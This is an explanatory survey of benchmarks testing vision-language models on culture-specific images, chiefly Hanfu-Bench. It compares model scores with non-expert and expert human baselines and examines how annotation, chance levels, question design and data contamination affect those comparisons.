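# How vision-language models compare with non-experts and experts on culture-specific images

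## Culture-specific image questions and human baselines

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test these models largely through visual question answering, which means answering questions about one or more images. Many of the questions, such as "How many dogs are on the sofa?", require only eyesight and common sense. A culture-specific question also requires knowledge that mainly members or students of one culture have.

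*Hanfu-Bench* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and six people on pictures of hanfu, the historical dress of the Han Chinese. For example, they had to decide whether a robe's style belonged to the Qin and Han, Wei and Jin, Tang, Song or Ming period. Someone who knows nothing about historical clothing can describe the robe's colour, wide sleeves and crossed collar, but has to guess its period. A hobbyist can use cues like those listed in the paper: a one-piece robe with panels wrapped diagonally around the body points to Qin and Han, a long light silk scarf to Tang, and a skirt known as the *mamian qun* to Ming. Such cues are often not enough, because some features appear in more than one period. Tang men and people under the Ming both wore round collars, for instance, so the viewer has to consider the collar together with the sleeves, the fastening and the rest of the outfit,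 which takes a specialist or at least a very keen hobbyist.

In 1939, the art historian Erwin Panofsky distinguished between describing what is visible in a picture, recognising its conventional subjects, and interpreting what it reveals about the outlook behind it. In his terms, dating a robe is recognition, while explaining why a bride would choose it is interpretation. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test these models should borrow from schemes like this, because existing tests often stop at naming things. In one example, a photograph of a rice cake from the Philippines, the test questions cover the cake's name and when people sell it, but not whether it has a religious meaning or who usually makes it.

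Even recognition can be more or less specific. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, uses an earlier distinction between recognising a castle and recognising Windsor Castle, and adds questions about a site's history, location and official status.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Like the hobbyist, a model has to pick up the cue and connect it with a period. In nearly all current vision-language models, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model takes in these lists as tokens, the units it also uses for text, along with the tokens of the question. It then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast this design with an older one, the dual encoder, which processes picture and text separately and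 selects the text that best matches the picture.

The image does not label the skirt as Ming, so the model must rely on a link between skirt and dynasty learned in training. It can fail because the encoder lost the detail of the collar or because training left that link weak, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

For a single-image question, Zhou and colleagues told each model in a short Chinese instruction that it was an expert on hanfu, then gave it the picture, the question and the options and asked for one letter in reply. A multi-image question requires choosing among or comparing several pictures, such as identifying which of four garments dates from after the Tang dynasty.

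Studies usually sort the models into closed and open. A closed model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, is available only through its maker's service, while anyone can download the trained weights of an open model, such as Qwen2.5-VL. Researchers can rerun an open model on the same weights years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Pro with open models that mostly had between 7 and 25 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The makers of the closed models do not publish their sizes, but they are probably much larger, so a gap between closed and open models in a study like this may be due in good part to size.

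### Scoring and chance level

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the model's letter either matches the answer key (the answers the benchmark counts as correct) or doesn't. Choosing the wrong options is harder. *ChinaHeritaQA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains five-option questions about World Heritage sites in China. The wrong options include a site of the same type, a site in the same province, another Chinese site and a site outside China. Telling a pagoda from a cathedral can be enough to rule out the site outside China.

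This bears on the chance level, the score that random guessing would produce. With five options it is 20%, with four 25%, and a guesser who can rule out one option in five is already at 25%. Kang and colleagues drew on ten benchmarks whose chance levels ran from 20% to 50%, and cut every question down to two options so that they could pool the results. A rough way to compare scores without doing that is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to perfection a score covers:

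(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score when a question has two options, and half of the way when it has five. An overall average can also mix different chance levels within one benchmark. In Hanfu-Bench, the question of whether a garment suits a man or a woman has two possible answers, the question about its general type has three, and most others have four or more.

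The alternative is to let the model answer in its own words. Guessing then rarely works and there are no wrong options to eliminate, but somebody has to decide whether "tulip glass" is close enough to "slim-waisted glass". Exact word matching marks too many good answers wrong. Awal and colleagues therefore used a model judge, a language model that graded each answer by comparing it with up to five written by local people. The judge agreed with human graders on 79% of GPT-4's answers, 76% of those from the open model InternVL and 73% of Gemini's. Disagreement on 21% to 27% of answers is a lot of noise if the models under comparison are a few points apart, and the rate differs between models.

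*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, reports that open-ended and multiple-choice tests of culture can lead to different conclusions, because a fixed list of answers leaves no room for partial knowledge or for other locally plausible answers. The number of options also affects scores. When Kang and colleagues asked 192 questions both with two options and with the original two to five, people scored 16 to 21 percentage points lower on the original version, and models scored 18 to 26 points lower. Human and model scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same format.

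### Expertise and membership

"People who know the culture" can mean people who have studied a subject or people who belong to the culture. These are separate scales, one running from non-expert to specialist and the other from outsider to insider. A curator in Boston who has spent twenty years on Ming textiles is a specialist but an outsider, while an accountant in Chengdu may be an insider to Chinese culture and not know which dynasty a robe comes from.

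Zhang and colleagues compared models with native Chinese speakers, who were cultural insiders but were not recruited for expertise in architecture or history. When asked to name the heritage site in a photograph, the participants got 76% right, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that runs on a single graphics card, got 95%. The participants answered only 50 questions of each type, but the gap is still wider than the margin of error of roughly 12 points on either side of their score. On the reverse task, picking the photograph that shows a named site, the model led by 93% to 84%, a lead about as large as the margin of error. There is some reason to doubt that the model would do as well against an architectural historian, because the study's five other open models named the site 79% to 95% of the time but identified the dynasty of the buildings only 49% to 63% of the time.

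Whether a question calls for cultural familiarity or specialist training depends on what it asks. Awal and colleagues asked their question writers for questions that would be easy for someone from their own culture and hard for outsiders, such as the name of the pot in which Ethiopians prepare coffee (a *jebena*). People who grew up in the culture can answer these without formal training. Working out when a Chinese robe was made takes knowledge that most Chinese people do not pick up at home.

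It is also hard to determine who belongs to a culture. Researchers nearly always use a country or a language to represent one, which Bagheri Nezhad accepts as unavoidable to some extent but calls a partial view. Awal and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their Nigerian and Rwandan participants agreed with their compatriots less often than participants elsewhere did.

### What a human baseline is for

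A human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, used as a reference for judging models. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce visual question answering benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and about 28 others gave a score but not the number of people tested. Researchers may collect human baselines for quite different reasons.

Researchers often report human scores only to show that the questions are answerable. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaRVL, a dataset in which a model reads a statement about a pair of pictures and decides whether it is true. To check the labels, the researchers had two new people judge each of 200 examples per language without seeing the original labels. Their judgments matched those labels 96% of the time on average. This is good evidence that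 the labels are sound, but it is not an estimate of how well the public would do.

A score of this kind can be a very poor measure of ordinary human ability. For V*, a test of small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. Participants in Kang and colleagues' study scored 60.6% on a sample of the same items, although they had only two options per item, read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. The original score may well be right for people who can zoom in. Kang and colleagues showed the pictures at a fixed size, which may have made some details impossible to see.

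A baseline can also represent the level of a typical person, which depends on who is sampled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. This is sensible for general abilities, but for culture-specific questions it leaves open which population the sample should represent. Representative adults from Ohio would nearly all be outsiders to hanfu, while those from Chengdu would mostly be insiders who have never studied it. Both groups would provide a non-expert baseline, meaning the score of people without special knowledge of the subject, but there is no reason to expect their scores to be the same.

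The remaining use of a human baseline is to show how well specialists perform. An expert baseline is the score of people with special knowledge of the subject, so its value depends on what counts as special knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires anyone who describes a baseline as "expert" to state the participants' specific field, number and qualifications, and how they were recruited. Cultural benchmarks could use the same rule. In Hanfu-Bench, the expert humans are three people "familiar with Hanfu", which could describe a museum curator or an enthusiastic member of a student club.

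Test conditions affect how models compare with people. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 scored higher than people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 scored higher than people who had the question in advance and unlimited time.

### From 2021 to 2026

Culture-specific image tests grew out of a concern that image datasets favoured some regions. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of computer vision, took its categories from an English lexical database, and Liu and colleagues argued in 2021 that the result leaned towards North America and Western Europe. For MaRVL, they had native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish choose both the concepts and the pictures. They asked for things common in daily life and discouraged unusual items of heritage or folklore, so the dataset leans towards what people in a culture know without studying.

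In the same month, *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, a set of 886 four-option questions about images from Western countries, East Asia, South Asia and Africa, mostly stills from films and television series. The two models tested scored 54% and 60% overall and did worst on East Asia. The human participants, who lived in the United Kingdom and the United States, scored 89% overall and 83% on East Asia. Their scores on the non-Western images are an early outsider baseline. Outsiders did so well partly because Yin and colleagues told their question writers to use common English expressions and avoid proper names specific to one region.

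By 2024 researchers wanted questions that outsiders would find hard. CulturalVQA, a free-text benchmark by Awal and colleagues, covers 11 countries. They criticized GD-VCR for using only film scenes and MaRVL for mostly testing counting and spatial reasoning on pictures from different places. CVQA, also from 2024, has about 9,000 multiple-choice questions in many languages. Benchmarks on single subjects, especially food, appeared around the same time.

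Several image-question sets from 2025 and 2026 cover one subject in depth. Hanfu-Bench (June 2025) shifted the emphasis from place to time by asking how Chinese dress changed over some two thousand years. VULCA-Bench, which spans several cultures, followed in January 2026, ChinaHeritaQA in June and Tanawpamana in October. Not all of these sets compare models with experts. For Hanfu-Bench, Zhou and colleagues tested both people who knew hanfu and people who did not. A year later, Zhang and colleagues compared models only with native speakers on ChinaHeritaQA, which asks about dynasties and the uses of buildings.

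## How experts build the question sets

To make Hanfu-Bench, Zhou and colleagues first collected 902 outfits. They scraped product photographs from seven hanfu shops on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that had high sales or good recommendations on social media. They also took screenshots from seven television dramas, three with a Tang setting, two Song, one Ming and one Qin. Members of a university hanfu club contributed photographs from real life.

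The pictures show modern clothes in historical styles, so the question about period concerns an outfit's style, not its age. A label such as Ming or Tang is correct if knowledgeable people in today's hanfu scene recognise the outfit as that style. A textile historian would probably agree most of the time, but the procedure included no comparison with museum pieces or excavated clothing.

The researchers then removed duplicate pictures and any writing that might give away the answer, cropped out other people, and erased irrelevant background by hand. All five models did better overall when the researchers left the background in.

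Each outfit went to three annotators from a pool of nine. They first judged whether the pictures were clear, whether the features stood out and whether each picture added a new angle, and a picture stayed only if all three approved it. Then they filled in eight fields. Three describe the whole outfit: its type, its period and the gender it suits. "Type" separates traditional hanfu from "improved" hanfu, such as a *mamian qun* with a modern shirt, and from modern clothes with a few Han elements. The other five cover the sleeves, the collar, the front closure (*jin*), the lower garment and the outer layer. For each field the annotators had a fixed list of values and an illustrated guide, and they could write their own description or choose "none" or "unsure".

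The researchers kept a label only if all three annotators agreed on it, and otherwise recorded the feature as "unsure". This left 496 outfits in 1,192 pictures, with an average of 4.74 identified features per outfit.

### What unanimity does to the answer key

Requiring three identical answers filters out most wrong labels if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator dates 80% of outfits correctly and chooses each of the four wrong periods 5% of the time. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and all three choose the same wrong period 4 × 0.05³ = 0.05% of the time. About one agreed label in a thousand is then wrong, but nearly half of the outfits get no label.

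Annotators tend to make the same mistakes. If three annotators each misjudge a Ming outfit 20% of the time, independently, and always take it for Song, all three agree on the wrong answer 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and 1.5% of the unanimous labels are wrong. Requiring unanimity doesn't catch an error that all three learned from the same guide. The nine annotators worked from one guide, and five of them belonged to a hanfu club, so some shared errors are likely. The unanimous labels are still probably quite reliable as a record of what hanfu enthusiasts think.

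The drawback is that the test leaves out disputed cases. These probably include transitional styles and outfits whose collar points to one period and whose sleeves point to another, where a specialist's knowledge would matter most. People with a background similar to the annotators' will also agree with such an answer key more often than they would agree about hanfu in general.

Zhou and colleagues dropped 406 outfits because they were disputed, were duplicates or had poor pictures, but do not report how many were dropped for each reason. They say that relying on experts and three-way agreement limited the size of the dataset.

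### From a label to a question

In an invented example, three annotators use the researchers' lists to label a shop photograph of a woman in a jacket and skirt, with a long vest over the jacket. All three record traditional hanfu, female, Ming, a standing collar, a front that overlaps and closes at the side (*da jin*), and a *mamian qun*, a pleated skirt with flat panels. They also agree on *pipa* sleeves, which widen along the arm and narrow at the wrist, like the lute of that name. For the vest, two choose *bijia*, a sleeveless garment, and the third chooses *banbi*, which has half-length sleeves. Because they disagree, the outer layer becomes "unsure" and the outfit produces no question about it.

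A program turns the other seven labels into questions with fixed templates. For a single-image question about period, it asks which period the style belongs to and combines the agreed label with others from the same list:

- A. Tang
- B. Ming
- C. Song
- D. Wei and Jin

The question about the collar might offer round, standing, cross and square as options, with B as the answer key. The program checks that exactly one option is correct and that no option appears twice.

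In a multi-image question, the same photograph becomes one of four options. One template asks which garment dates from after the Tang. Answering it requires knowledge of names and dates, and the program has to choose three other outfits labeled Tang or earlier, because a later one, such as a Song robe, would also be correct. Another template asks which collar differs from the rest. The program could put the standing collar next to three cross collars, and a viewer who has never heard either term could find the odd one out by careful comparison.

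The templates produced 1,721 single-image and 2,465 multi-image questions, spread unevenly over the eight features:

| Feature | Values on the list | Single-image questions | Multi-image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 3 | 217 | 288 |
| Gender | 2 | 485 | 642 |
| Period | 5 | 138 | 374 |
| Sleeves | 6 | 121 | 159 |
| Front closure | 3 | 291 | 385 |
| Collar | 6 | 183 | 240 |
| Lower garment | 4 | 169 | 224 |
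| Outer layer | 6 | 117 | 153 |

Gender questions, which take the least historical knowledge, make up 28% of the single-image set, while period questions make up only 8%. Some of this imbalance is deliberate, since annotators dated only traditional hanfu and many outfits have no outer layer. More than half of the single-image questions (993 of 1,721) are about a feature with only two or three possible values. If the rest all have four options, random guessing would score about 35% on the whole set, not 25%.

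Hanfu-Bench uses fixed templates, so every single-image question about period has the same wording. A careless writer cannot slip in a clue, and the phrasing cannot explain a difference between the scores for Tang and Ming outfits on those questions. But no template covers who would have worn the outfit, on what occasion, or what its decoration meant. Apart from the questions that require only comparison, Hanfu-Bench tests recognition, in the sense used in the previous section.

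Templates have worked less well for art. In *VQArt-Bench*, Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo (2025) criticise AQUA, an earlier set of questions about paintings that was generated by rule from descriptions. "Human" and "person" make up more than 30% of the correct answers in its test set, so a model can do fairly well by favouring those answers. The answer to one question, "What animal is on the shirt?", is "Human". Hanfu-Bench avoids such errors because people, rather than a parser, supplied its labels.

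### Native speakers as question writers

*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes the SEA-VL question set for Southeast Asia, in which a native speaker wrote a question about each picture in the local language and two other native speakers reviewed it. The instructions called for questions about things like dress, food, religious practice and architecture. They ruled out generic questions ("What color is the shirt?"), questions about facts with no cultural content, such as the number of people, and questions answerable without the picture.

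For a Polish benchmark, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), annotators wrote one to ten questions per picture, on subjects from sculpture to sport. The questions are multiple-choice, yes-or-no or open-ended.

Writers can ask about things that templates cannot, such as what a gesture means or when people eat a dish. But the answer key starts from one person's knowledge, and reviewers who read a finished question may accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves. A safer check is to have new people answer without seeing the key, as Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues did for MaRVL. The SEA-VL reviewers revised weak questions instead of discarding them, which probably keeps more of the awkward cases than Hanfu-Bench's method does.

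Writing questions is also slow, and many teams now have a model do part of it. For *Rice-VL* (2025), a benchmark on Southeast Asia, GPT-4 drafted two questions per picture from the picture's metadata, trained annotators added five more, and annotators from the region reviewed them all.

### Models that draft and people who check

For India, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) gave models a larger share of the work in *IndicVisionBench*. They started with 615 photographs that volunteers, including some of the researchers, had taken on their own devices. To fill gaps in region and topic, people they describe as cultural experts added 3,502 openly licensed pictures from Google Search, aiming for about 100 per state or territory. People then wrote a few keywords for each picture, a vision-language model expanded these into a detailed caption, and two versions of Google's Gemini drafted six questions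 from it. One of the six contains a false assumption that the model under test has to notice and reject. Human reviewers corrected all the drafts. Including translations and other tasks, the benchmark has more than 37,000 questions and answers.

People supply the keywords and remove mistakes, but Gemini selects what the questions test. Gemini 2.5 Flash then came first on all six types of question in English. Its lead was largest on questions with a false assumption, where it averaged 5.79 out of 10 and second-placed GPT-4o averaged 2.95. Some of this lead may come from Gemini's role in creating the questions, since one Gemini model's traps and phrasing tend to resemble another's. That can't explain all of it, because Gemini also led in all ten Indian languages on the benchmark's separate text-reading test, for which Wikisource volunteers had verified the answers.

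Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, built CultureVerse, a dataset covering 188 countries and regions. GPT-4o read Wikipedia articles and listed concepts in 15 categories, such as dishes, landmarks and festivals. The researchers merged duplicates, kept only concepts that appeared at least twice in the documents on a country, and had GPT-4o remove generic ones such as "steak", which left 19,682. They downloaded five pictures of each concept from Google Images, and GPT-4o wrote up to three questions per concept, one on recognising it, one on background knowledge and one on an imagined scene. The test set has 31,382 questions on 11,085 of the better-known concepts.

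Ten annotators checked the test set, with two labelling each item and a third verifying it. They judged 98.6% of the recognition questions, 96.5% of the knowledge questions and 93.2% of the scene questions correct, and the researchers repaired or dropped the rest. These rates are high, but a correct question can still test very little. One printed example on Peking opera asks which instrument traditionally accompanies it (the *jinghu*, a small fiddle), which is a fair test. Another asks what the face paint and elaborate costume might symbolise, but its wrong options include the weather in the story and the importance of technology, which one can rule out without the picture or any knowledge of China.

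GPT-4o scored highest on all three types of question in CultureVerse, about 3 to 4 percentage points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was also a strong general model at the time, so its lead does not prove that it benefited from drafting answers. But if GPT-4o wrote a subtly wrong answer that the annotators missed, it is the model most likely to repeat the error and be marked correct.

To build VQArt-Bench, Alfarano and colleagues downloaded about 30,000 pictures with their Wikipedia articles, dropped any with an article of under 400 words, and had a language model keep only the sentences that describe the work itself. Four more programs, each using a language model, then ran in sequence. The first proposed topics and had to cite a supporting passage for each, the second wrote an open question, the third turned it into a multiple-choice question with plausible wrong answers, and the fourth rejected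 trivial or ambiguous results. This produced 14,463 questions. Expert annotators reviewed a quarter of them and found no invented content in more than 98% of those they reviewed.

That check shows that the questions match the pictures, but it is weaker evidence that each question has only one defensible answer. In one example, the question is which element of a painting most directly expresses a doctrine about the Virgin Mary, and the options are a palm frond, the crescent moon, a mirror and a ring of cherubs. The moon and the mirror are both traditional emblems of Mary, so an art historian might well hesitate between them. VQArt-Bench also includes many questions about counting (1,710) and location (2,100), some of which depend on eyesight more than on knowledge of art history.

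Error rates depend on what the checkers look for. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 200 machine-written question-answer pairs. About 95% of the answers were faithful to the Wikipedia text, but only about 90% of the questions were clear and had a single correct answer. Typical faults were a "where" question that did not specify a region or a country, and an answer of "coconut" where the source had "lentils and coconut". For *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark on everyday life in 16 regions, three people reviewed 313 questions that a model had rephrased, and a majority flagged 39. Roughly one machine-written question in ten may need repair, so a team that checks only a sample leaves many faulty questions in the set.

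### Questions written to defeat a model

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a text-only benchmark, is the clearest case of people using AI help to write hard questions. Participants described customs they knew from experience, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues, and an AI helper turned each custom into a four-option question. The writer then tested the question on GPT-3.5-turbo, saw the model's answer and confidence, and could revise the question to make it harder. Suggested tactics included negating the question and adding an option that would be right in the United States. For example, a question about when young people in Germany start drinking could include 21, the US legal drinking age, as a wrong option.

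This produced more than 3,600 questions. The researchers removed those that did not concern a particular region, leaving just over 3,000. Five people then answered each remaining question. They had to hold the relevant nationality and have lived mainly in that country before the age of 18. They could choose several options, or say they didn't know or that no option was right. The researchers kept an answer only if at least four of the five people chose it. This left 1,696 questions, 142 of them with more than one correct answer.

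Allowing several correct answers keeps questions that the unanimity rule in Hanfu-Bench would remove. Chinese people eat with both chopsticks and spoons, and a key with only "chopsticks" would penalise a model for also choosing "spoons". Requiring at least four of five locals to agree on the keyed answer still excludes customs on which a country is divided. It also affects the human baseline, because a score based on those same locals could hardly fall much below 80%. Chiu and colleagues report 92.4% for people.

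Selecting questions that a model gets wrong lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. Suppose models A and B each know 70% of the answers in a pool, and B is no more likely to miss the questions A misses than any others. If the researchers keep only the questions A misses, A scores 0% on the final set and B still scores 70%, even though they know the same amount. In practice, models learn from similar text and make some of the same mistakes, so B's score falls too, by an amount that depends on how similar it is to A.

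In a pilot by Chiu and colleagues with 252 questions, writers revised questions over ten rounds to fool a model, with no other AI help. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 49% to 38%, and that of the stronger GPT-4-turbo fell from 61% to 50%. The accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell by about 39%, more than that of the model the writers were trying to fool. The questions became harder for all the models tested, but not equally, so a ranking based on them partly depends on which model the writers tried to fool. The researchers suggest having writers try to fool several models, including stronger ones.

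The distortion in the final set does not look extreme, because GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, ahead of smaller models such as Mistral 7B. The comparison with people is a bigger problem, because the procedure favours questions that a model finds hard and then drops those on which people disagree. Both steps widen the gap between people and models, and readers cannot tell from the two final scores alone how much of the gap existed beforehand.

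Difficult questions can also contain accidental clues. Chiu and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the question and chose the option closest in meaning to the name of the country, as measured by a standard text-comparison model. It got 40% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then made a harder version in which a model must judge each of the four options separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are correct. This lowers the chance level to 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

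### Pictures the models may have seen before

Developers train vision-language models on vast numbers of web pictures, often with the text around them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on pictures similar to those in the dataset, which would inflate their scores. Shop photographs are a particular risk because product pages often name the style of the garment, so a model could have learned the picture together with its answer. Erasing the writing inside the picture does not prevent this. The dataset has also been public since 2025, and although its licence forbids training on it, someone could still do so.

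Other teams have reduced the risk that models saw the test material in training, but have not eliminated it. The 615 volunteer photographs in IndicVisionBench are much less likely to have been online than its 3,502 pictures from the web. Liu, Jin and colleagues kept the training and test pictures in CultureVerse separate. This helps with the models they trained themselves, but not with a model that had already seen the same Google results. They also relied on Wikipedia articles, which are almost certainly in every model's training data. Chiu and colleagues object to web-based benchmarks for this reason, and had their writers work from personal experience.

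BLEnD-Vis uses 4,916 pictures generated with a Google image model instead of existing photographs. Because the pictures were new, no other model could have memorised them. However, they show the image model's version of a Nigerian breakfast or a Korean school lunch, and any stereotypes in them become part of the test.

### Who counted as an expert

Zhou and colleagues chose their eight features by drawing on published literature and talking to hanfu experts. Four of the researchers and five members of a hanfu club applied the labels. The paper describes these nine people as having expertise in hanfu but does not present any of them as a historian of dress. A keen club member may be as good as a curator at telling a *bijia* from a *banbi* in a shop photograph, and possibly better, since many of the pictures come from the shops where club members buy their clothes. Dating an unusual robe requires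 deeper expertise, and the study relies largely on its unanimity rule to make up for this.

Other papers use "expert" much more broadly. The ten annotators who checked CultureVerse, whom Liu, Jin and colleagues also describe as experts, came from a contracting company. They were between 20 and 36 years old, had at least a bachelor's degree in subjects such as education, languages and history, and could use a search engine. Three people checked each question, so each annotator judged about 9,400 questions on average, with items from at least 56 countries. A graduate with a search engine can easily confirm that Brunelleschi engineered the dome of Florence Cathedral, but would find it much harder to check what a visitor would see at the festival of Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos. The keyed answer to that question is that a parade with traditional music and dance best expresses the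 site's religious importance, which someone who had grown up with the festival might have questioned.

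## Hanfu-Bench: five models, non-experts and experts on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues recruited six people to take the Hanfu-Bench test, three familiar with hanfu and three unfamiliar with it. None of them had labelled the test's pictures. One of the six also appears among the hanfu club members who judged computer-generated designs in another part of the study. That person was probably one of the three experts, in which case the expert group shared some conventions with the club members who helped write the answer key. The questions are in Chinese, so the non-experts were presumably familiar with Chinese culture but had no special knowledge of its historical dress.

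The benchmark has 4,186 questions, far too many for a volunteer to answer. For the comparison with people, the researchers selected 20 single-image and 20 multi-image questions on each of the eight features, 160 of each kind, with the correct answers spread evenly over the possible labels.

The two closed models were GPT-4o from OpenAI and Doubao-1.5-vision from ByteDance. The three open models, MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5, all come from Chinese developers.

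| | Single-image (160 questions) | Multi-image (160 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (3 people) | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Non-experts (3 people) | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision (closed) | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 (open) | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| InternVL2.5 (open) | 50.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 48.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the multi-image questions right on average, or 40 of 160, because each offers four pictures. MiniCPM got 44 right. On the single-image questions, guessing would score about 30%, if every feature with at least four possible values comes with four options.

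The experts disagreed with the annotators' unanimous answer key on more than a fifth of the single-image questions. Some of the annotators' agreement may have come from their illustrated guide, which the test-takers apparently did not have.

### The summary and the table

In the abstract, unchanged in the published version, Zhou and colleagues write that closed models perform comparably to non-experts and fall short of experts by 10%, while open models lag further behind. The figure for experts is about right, since the two closed models scored 11 points below them on average across both kinds of question. But the closed models also scored 8 points above the non-experts, so "comparably" understates their performance. All four closed-model scores are higher than the corresponding non-expert scores. The smallest gap is on multi-image questions, where GPT-4o scored 66.7% and non-experts scored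 64.6%.

The two models also had different leads over the non-experts, which the average doesn't show. Doubao led by 12 points on single images and 10 on several images, while GPT-4o led by 8 on single images and 2 on several.

The table and abstract of Hanfu-Bench contradict a sentence in its results section, which says that the open models outperform non-experts and the closed models do worse than non-experts. The sentence evidently swaps "open" and "closed".

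### Two sets of questions

Zhou and colleagues also ran the five models on the whole benchmark. Doubao scored 82.3% on the full single-image set, but the experts did not take the full set, so this score can't be compared with theirs. On the 160 questions that both answered, Doubao scored 70.0% and the experts scored 77.5%.

The mistake would overstate the weaker models' relative performance even more. All five models scored above 61% on the full single-image set, so comparing those scores with the non-experts' 57.9% would make every model seem to know more about hanfu than an ordinary person. But on the shared questions, the three open models scored lower than the non-experts.

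The full set is easier partly because of its mix of questions. Gender is the subject of 28% of its 1,721 questions, and every model got at least 88% of these right. In the balanced subset the share is one eighth. The middle column below is a recalculation that gives each of the eight features the same weight:

| Single-image questions | Full set as it stands | Full set, features weighted equally | Balanced subset |
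|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-vision | 82.3% | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 74.5% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 71.5% | 63.8% | 50.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 68.0% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.4% | 55.2% | 48.3% |

Equal weighting accounts for 3 to 8 points of the drop. Balancing the labels is the most likely cause of most of the remaining 7 to 13 points. If 80% of the outfits in the question set close at the side, a model that always answers "side" scores 80% on that feature without looking at the clothes. If the researchers then pick questions so that each of the three closures is correct equally often, the same model scores 33%. Real models are less crude, but they tend to choose common answers when unsure.

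The choice of prompt may also affect the comparison. Hanfu-Bench tried five wordings of the instructions and, for the full sets, reports each model's best score. Choosing the best of five after seeing the results raises a score slightly through luck alone, by at most about one point with 1,721 questions. The paper does not specify which wording it used for the 160-question subset. If it again took the best of five, luck could raise a model's score there by up to about 4 points, because smaller sets give noisier scores. The people had only one attempt, so their scores did not benefit in this way.

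The full sets are still better for comparing models with each other because the margin of error on 1,721 questions is about 2 points. Doubao's 4.6-point lead over GPT-4o on single images is therefore probably real, while its 3.75-point lead on the subset would be weak evidence by itself. Among the open models, InternVL led on the full single-image set, but MiniCPM led on the subset.

### Scores by feature

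The full sets are also large enough to show which features the models found hard. Each cell gives the single-image score, then the multi-image score, in per cent:

| Feature | MiniCPM | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 71 / 22 | 75 / 38 | 78 / 33 | 75 / 55 | 80 / 47 |
| Gender | 90 / 59 | 88 / 89 | 94 / 73 | 96 / 94 | 94 / 95 |
| Period | 45 / 23 | 43 / 46 | 45 / 34 | 73 / 63 | 77 / 84 |
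| Sleeves | 51 / 26 | 64 / 35 | 66 / 19 | 70 / 60 | 68 / 100 |
| Front closure | 66 / 19 | 41 / 32 | 78 / 29 | 61 / 48 | 82 / 62 |
| Collar | 50 / 27 | 54 / 52 | 56 / 33 | 59 / 68 | 71 / 70 |
| Lower garment | 68 / 34 | 41 / 54 | 44 / 38 | 89 / 76 | 93 / 75 |
| Outer layer | 50 / 34 | 37 / 52 | 50 / 38 | 73 / 69 | 62 / 72 |
| All questions | 68 / 34 | 61 / 55 | 71 / 43 | 78 / 70 | 82 / 76 |

Period is the feature that depends most on historical knowledge. From single images, the open models dated 43% to 45% of the outfits correctly and the closed ones 73% to 77%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had trouble dating other objects. It got 42.8% right on hanfu and 43.4% on *Seeing Time* (2026), a benchmark of 887 pictures of Chinese fans, jade and porcelain from five dynasties. After training on examples from that benchmark, it reached 56.6%.

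On other features the closed models have no consistent advantage. InternVL identified the front closure more often than GPT-4o, 78% to 61%. GPT-4o did better than Doubao on the outer layer, 73% to 62%, but worse on single images overall.

Doubao's 100% on multi-image sleeve questions is almost certainly an artefact. No other score on those questions exceeds 60%, and Doubao got only 68% on sleeve questions with one image. Weighting its eight multi-image scores by the number of questions gives a total of 77.2%, but Hanfu-Bench reports 75.95%. The same calculation for GPT-4o matches its reported total exactly. Doubao probably gave no usable answer to some questions and was scored only on the rest, which would mean its 100% comes from a small number of sleeve questions.

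The same thing may have happened in the comparison with people. Doubao's multi-image score of 74.48% cannot come from a single pass over 160 questions, because 119 correct answers give 74.38% and 120 give 75%. It does match 108 correct out of 145. Counting the other 15 as wrong would lower the score to 67.5%, about level with GPT-4o. The score could also be an average over several runs, which may also explain why three of the other model scores don't match a whole number of correct answers.

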